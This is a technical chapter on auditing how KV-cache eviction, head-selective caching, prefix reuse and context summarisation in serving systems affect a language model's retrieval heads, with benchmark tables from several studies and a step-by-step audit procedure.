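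## Checking what the serving system drops from the cache

The tests described so far assume that the keys and values of earlier tokens stay in the cache, unless the model's own design limits them. In deployment, the serving software may delete most of these keys and values to save memory. A head that retrieves well in the analyst's tests may then have nothing to retrieve, and the finding would not apply to the model as deployed.

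*PACE* (Chatterjee, 2026) puts the cache of Qwen3-8B at 144 KiB per token, or 147 GB for a million tokens. A 24 GB graphics card can't hold that, so some systems limit the cache's size and evict tokens to stay within the limit. Eviction is permanent, whereas a trained selector that skips a token for one query can still pick it for the next. *Cache What Lasts* (2025) formalises this with a variable for each token that can change from 1 to 0 but never back. It is unclear how many commercial services evict tokens, so the analyst has to find out whether each system does.

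### What each policy does to a retrieval head

StreamingLLM, H2O and SnapKV select which tokens to keep. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) and *RazorAttention* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) instead select which heads keep a full cache. *DuoAttention* learns the selection by training, while *RazorAttention* bases it on attention scores. HeadKV gives each head its own cache budget instead of sorting the heads into two classes.

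| Policy | What stays in the cache | Effect on a retrieval head |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The first few tokens and the latest ones | It loses every needle older than the window |
| H2O | The tokens that have received the most attention so far, and the latest ones | It keeps a needle only if earlier queries attended to it enough |
| SnapKV | The tokens that the end of the prompt attends to most | It keeps the needle for the current question, but can lose the needle for the next one |
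| DuoAttention, RazorAttention | Everything for some heads, and the first and latest tokens for the rest | It works normally if it is on the list, and otherwise loses distant needles |
| HeadKV | A different number of tokens for each head | It depends on the head's budget |
| Quest | Everything, but each query reads only some pages of tokens | It can miss a needle now and find it later |

### When a later question needs a deleted fact

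Suppose a building handbook has four passages, and a user asks when the boiler was last serviced, then asks for the alarm code. The table shows how one retrieval head attends to the passages, leaving out attention to the questions' own tokens. The middle column gives the total attention each passage received before the first question.

| Passage | Weight from the first question | Earlier attention | Weight from the second question, with a full cache |
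|---|---|---|---|
| First token (sink) | 0.64 | Always kept | 0.60 |
| Boiler service date | 0.30 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Alarm code | 0.01 | 2 | 0.35 |
| History of the building | 0.03 | 40 | 0.02 |
| Residents' association | 0.02 | 25 | 0.02 |

The cache has room for the first token and two passages. H2O keeps the passages on the history and the residents' association, so the head can't help with either question. SnapKV keeps the passages on the boiler date and the history, so the head can help only with the first question. When the second question arrives, the softmax rescales the remaining weights of 0.60, 0.01 and 0.02 to 0.95, 0.02 and 0.03. The head looks idle, although it would have found the code with a full cache.

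Tang and colleagues show the same pattern in Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. They added two unrelated sentences to an 8,000-token document and asked the model about each. With H2O the model failed both questions, and with SnapKV it answered only the first. With RazorAttention it answered both, even with 70% of the cache removed. This is a single example, but larger tests gave consistent results.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SCBench*, tested 931 sessions with about five questions each and an average input of 227,000 tokens. For follow-up questions, they put the correct earlier answers into the conversation, so one mistake could not cause the next. They also tested separate requests that share a document, where the method has to compress the document before it sees any question. These are the scores for GLM-4-9B-1M when each method uses 1/32 of the cache:

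| Method | Exact retrieval, same conversation | Tasks that use the whole input, same conversation | Exact retrieval, separate requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 48.9 | 33.1 | 44.8 |
| SnapKV | 18.1 | 33.1 | 0.9 |
| StreamingLLM | 0.7 | 28.1 | 0.2 |
| Quest | 20.1 | 25.8 | 0.0 |

SnapKV matched the full cache on tasks such as summarising, so a test without exact retrieval would not have shown the damage. Quest's score of zero suggests that keeping every token is not enough if each query can read only a few of them. In attention maps from one retrieval task, the important tokens stayed much the same within an answer but changed from question to question, which helps explain the failures.

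Chatterjee tested much longer gaps, in coding sessions of 100,000 tokens. The user defines some classes and a fee rule, pastes in unrelated code over many turns, and then asks for functions that depend on the definitions. With the cache limited to 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B passed 30 of 75 hidden checks under H2O and 2 of 75 under SnapKV. It lost details such as the rounding mode under H2O, and wrote well-formed code with invented names under SnapKV. The model passed every check without eviction, but that session was only 8,000 tokens long, so it is unknown how well the model would do with a full cache at 100,000.

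The survey *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) advises against H2O for conversations. It suggests alternatives such as RocketKV-MT, which keeps every token in memory and limits only what the current turn reads.

*Make Each Token Count* (2026) provides some evidence in the other direction. Its learned eviction policy scored 14% higher than the full cache in conversations about images, with a budget of 512 tokens. But another language model judged the open-ended answers, and the policy had been trained on a related set of conversations. The result doesn't show that the policy would keep an arbitrary detail needed to answer a later question.

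### Keeping the right tokens may not be enough

Chatterjee also tried protecting the definitions from eviction, using a plan that listed what each later step would need. In a second change, the software closed the gaps that evicted tokens had left in the position numbers. It did this by rotating the kept keys to new positions, so that no kept token was more than 8,192 positions from the query. Qwen3-8B passed these shares of the checks in ten new sessions:

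| Eviction policy | Original positions | Renumbered positions |
|---|---|---|
| H2O | 42% | 63% |
| H2O with protected definitions | 63% | 97% |

When the definitions were protected and tokens kept their original positions, all the needed tokens were in the cache, but 30,000 to 80,000 positions away. The model often repeated the facts correctly but applied them wrongly.

Chatterjee attributes this to distance, but the runs with original positions also used YaRN to extend the model's range, so distance was not the only difference. In another experiment, with the definitions about 24,000 positions away, the pass rate varied from 56% to 93%. On Mistral-7B, renumbering did not significantly increase the number of passed checks when the definitions were protected. The result is a good reason to record positions as well as evictions, but the size of the distance effect is uncertain.

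### DuoAttention learns which heads need the full cache

Xiao and colleagues define a retrieval head by what happens when it loses its distant tokens. They give each KV head $h$ a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1, which mixes its normal output with the output it would have if it could attend only to the first and latest tokens:

$$\text{output}_h = g_h\,\text{full}_h + (1-g_h)\,\text{streaming}_h$$

All the gates start at 1, and the model's own parameters stay fixed. The training texts contain ten random 32-word passkeys, which the model has to repeat at the end. Training minimises

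$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} + 0.05\sum_h |g_h|$$

The first term measures how far the model's last hidden states differ from those of the unmodified model while it repeats the passkeys. The second pushes every gate towards zero, so a gate stays high only if lowering it would change those hidden states. After 2,000 steps, the heads with the highest gates keep a full cache and the others keep only the first and latest tokens.

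A long-context Llama-2-7B with a full cache for 25% of its heads, and a long-context Llama-3-8B with a full cache for 50% of its KV heads, scored nearly as well as the unmodified models on needle tests. The Llama-3 tests went up to about a million tokens. Llama-3-8B probably needs the larger share because four query heads share each KV head. If 15% of query heads needed distant tokens and were scattered at random, $1 - 0.85^4$, or about 48%, of the groups would contain at least one such head.

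On the same passkey data, the gates also identified useful heads in Mistral-7B better than attention scores did. This supports the warning that attention weights don't show how much a head contributes. But the training task is literal copying, so a head with a low gate value may still be needed for other kinds of retrieval.

### RazorAttention uses echo and induction scores

Without any training, Tang and colleagues repeat a string of, for example, 2,500 random tokens four times and compute an echo score and an induction score for each head. In the sequence A B C A B, an echo head at the second B attends to the first B, while an induction head attends to C. The top 1% of heads by echo score and the top 14% by induction score keep their full cache.

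A control on a question-answering task supports the choice. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored 46.9% with a full cache everywhere and 45.5% when only the chosen heads had one. It scored 40.7% when random heads had one and 40.8% when none did. The number of heads also matters. These are the same model's needle scores with the 1% of echo heads and different shares of induction heads:

| Induction heads with a full cache | Needle score |
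|---|---|
| 5% | 69.5% |
| 8% | 78.4% |
| 11% | 84.6% |
| 14% | 86.6% |
| All heads, no compression | 87.1% |

The score rises gradually, so the list has no obvious cutoff. Wu and colleagues' threshold for retrieval heads selected 3% to 6% of heads. Keeping a similar share here would lower the needle score by a fifth, although the two methods rank heads differently.

In the other heads, RazorAttention replaces the $N_d$ deleted tokens with one compensation token, whose key and value are the averages of the deleted keys and values. The softmax counts this token $N_d$ times. This preserves a general impression of the deleted text but not a needle, because one strongly matching key barely raises the average key's score, and the needle's value is averaged with all the others. Selectors that average keys have the same problem with scores.

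In more recent tests, this choice of heads lowered scores on tasks that require more than finding a single fact. Zhou and colleagues gave RazorAttention the same 15% of heads in Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. At 32,000 tokens, it found 99.8% of single needles, compared with 99.9% for the full model. Its score fell from 98.0% to 92.0% on a task that requires following chains of variable assignments, and from 38.3 to 29.2 on MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts.

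Like RTPurbo, both methods show that most heads can lose distant text with little harm to copying, but those heads may still matter for other long-range tasks. For example, following a chain may depend on heads that score low on random repeated tokens. Zhou and colleagues did not test this by restoring the cache of individual heads.

### How much a model can lose without retraining

*The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared six training-free sparse attention methods on nine tasks. The models had 4 to 72 billion parameters, the inputs were 16,000 to 128,000 tokens long, and the methods skipped up to 95% of the attention links. With the same amount of compute, a larger sparse model often did better than a smaller dense one, so developers have a strong incentive to use these methods.

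Accuracy fell little at 95% sparsity when a prompt contained one question with an answer in one place. With several questions, it fell substantially at 80% to 90%. When the answer required much of the text or several scattered facts, some methods already did worse at 50% to 67%. Quest usually did better than the two eviction methods, SnapKV and a version of SnapKV with a flexible budget for each head. Quest did worse than the flexible version on needles made of random symbols, possibly because it selects whole pages.

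A token budget that works for short inputs can be too small for long ones. Averaged over all methods and tasks, keeping the loss at about 20% required a budget of 10% of a 16,000-token input (about 1,600 tokens) and 5% of a 64,000-token input (about 3,200 tokens). The tests at 128,000 tokens included no eviction method, so this study provides no evidence on eviction beyond 64,000 tokens.

Eviction can do harm even when the prompt is short, because it can remove the model's own earlier reasoning from the cache. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Think on competition mathematics, with prompts of fewer than 300 tokens and reasoning that could run to 32,000. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 86.7% with a full cache and 43.3% with SnapKV.

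### Auditing the deployed cache

The analyst should begin by getting the serving configuration, including:

- the eviction policy, its budget, and whether it selects tokens per layer or per head
- the event that triggers eviction
- any list of heads that keep a full cache
- whether the software renumbers positions
- whether the cache survives from one turn to the next

A short test may never reach the point where the system starts evicting tokens. *Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that evicts at the start of a turn if the cache exceeds 600 MB, which would be about 4,000 tokens for Qwen3-8B. *FlowKV* (2025) describes other systems that compress the conversation again at every turn, so a fact has to survive many rounds of compression. The test should also reuse the cache the same way the deployed system does. If the test software resends and recomputes the whole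 transcript at every step, the deleted tokens return and the test misses the failure.

The analyst next reruns the head scores and ablations through the serving software, with random heads as a control. The needle should come early in the conversation, followed by several unrelated turns and then the question. The analyst also runs the same conversation with a full cache, using fixed text for the earlier answers so that both runs have the same history. Li and colleagues note that repetitive filler is easy to compress, so the other passages should closely resemble the needle, as in tests of a selector.

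During both runs, the analyst logs every eviction and calculates what share of the needed tokens is still in the cache. If $N_t$ is the set of tokens that step $t$ needs and $C_t$ the set in the cache, Chatterjee's measure is

$$\rho_t = \frac{|N_t \cap C_t|}{|N_t|}$$

Chatterjee takes the lowest value across the layers, so if one layer keeps six of a needle's ten tokens and every other layer keeps all ten, the result is 0.6. When the policy treats heads differently, the analyst should calculate the value separately for each head under study, since most heads in DuoAttention lose distant tokens by design.

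| Needle in the head's cache | Head's attention to it | Likely explanation if only the full-cache run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Eviction removed it |
| Yes | Much lower than with a full cache | The positions changed, or earlier evictions altered the query |
| Yes | Similar in both runs | The failure is in another head or a later layer |

To test the first explanation, the analyst restores the needle's saved keys and values before the model processes the question. When Chatterjee did this for evicted definitions, the model recalled them in five of five cases, compared with one of five without the restored entries. If the answer is still wrong, tokens processed after the eviction may also lack information they would normally have taken from the needle.

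### Reusing a prefix computed without steering

Serving systems also reuse parts of the cache. When a new request begins with text the system has already processed, the system loads the stored keys and values for that text and processes only the new tokens. *SwiftCache* (2026) calls this a prefix cache hit. According to Li and colleagues, the serving engines vLLM and SGLang do this, as do OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic.

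This can change a steering experiment. Suppose the system processed 90,000 tokens without a steering vector, and the analyst then steers the next 10,000. If a later head spreads its attention evenly, only 10% of it falls on steered tokens, compared with 100% in a test that steered from the start. Vitenko found that cached edits had little effect, which suggests that the difference may be small, at least for edits in later layers.

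The reverse error, in which an unsteered request loads a prefix that contains the edit, could affect other users. The system should reuse a prefix only when the vector, layer, strength and edited positions match. Comparing a cache hit with a fresh computation would show whether it follows this rule.

Similarly, a monitoring probe that reads activations as the model runs misses the tokens in a cached prefix, because the model doesn't recompute the residual stream for them. To cover those tokens, the system has to store the probe's earlier scores or process the prefix again.

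### When agent software replaces the context with a summary

Agent software may replace old messages with a summary when the context gets too long. This removes the original text, so even a cache that drops nothing holds only the summary of those messages. If the original states that fees are rounded to the nearest five cents and the summary mentions only "a fee rule", no head can retrieve the five-cent figure.

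Summarising the context can change which heads retrieve a fact, even if the summary keeps it. The fact is now closer to the question and may be worded differently, so a head that matched the original phrase may no longer respond. The analyst should rerun the head scores on the summarised text.

Li and colleagues tested a related method, LLMLingua-2, which shortened the input to a third of its length. In the multi-turn tests, Qwen2.5-72B's score for exact retrieval fell from 51.5 to 4.2, while its score on tasks that use the whole input rose from 38.9 to 46.2. A summary written for a particular task could preserve more, so these figures don't predict how well any given agent will do.

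The analyst should save the exact prompt after every summary and compare runs with the original text, the summary alone, and the summary plus the missing fact. If only the run with the summary alone fails, the summary caused the failure. The same test should cover instructions, because a summary can also drop a restriction that the user set early in a session.
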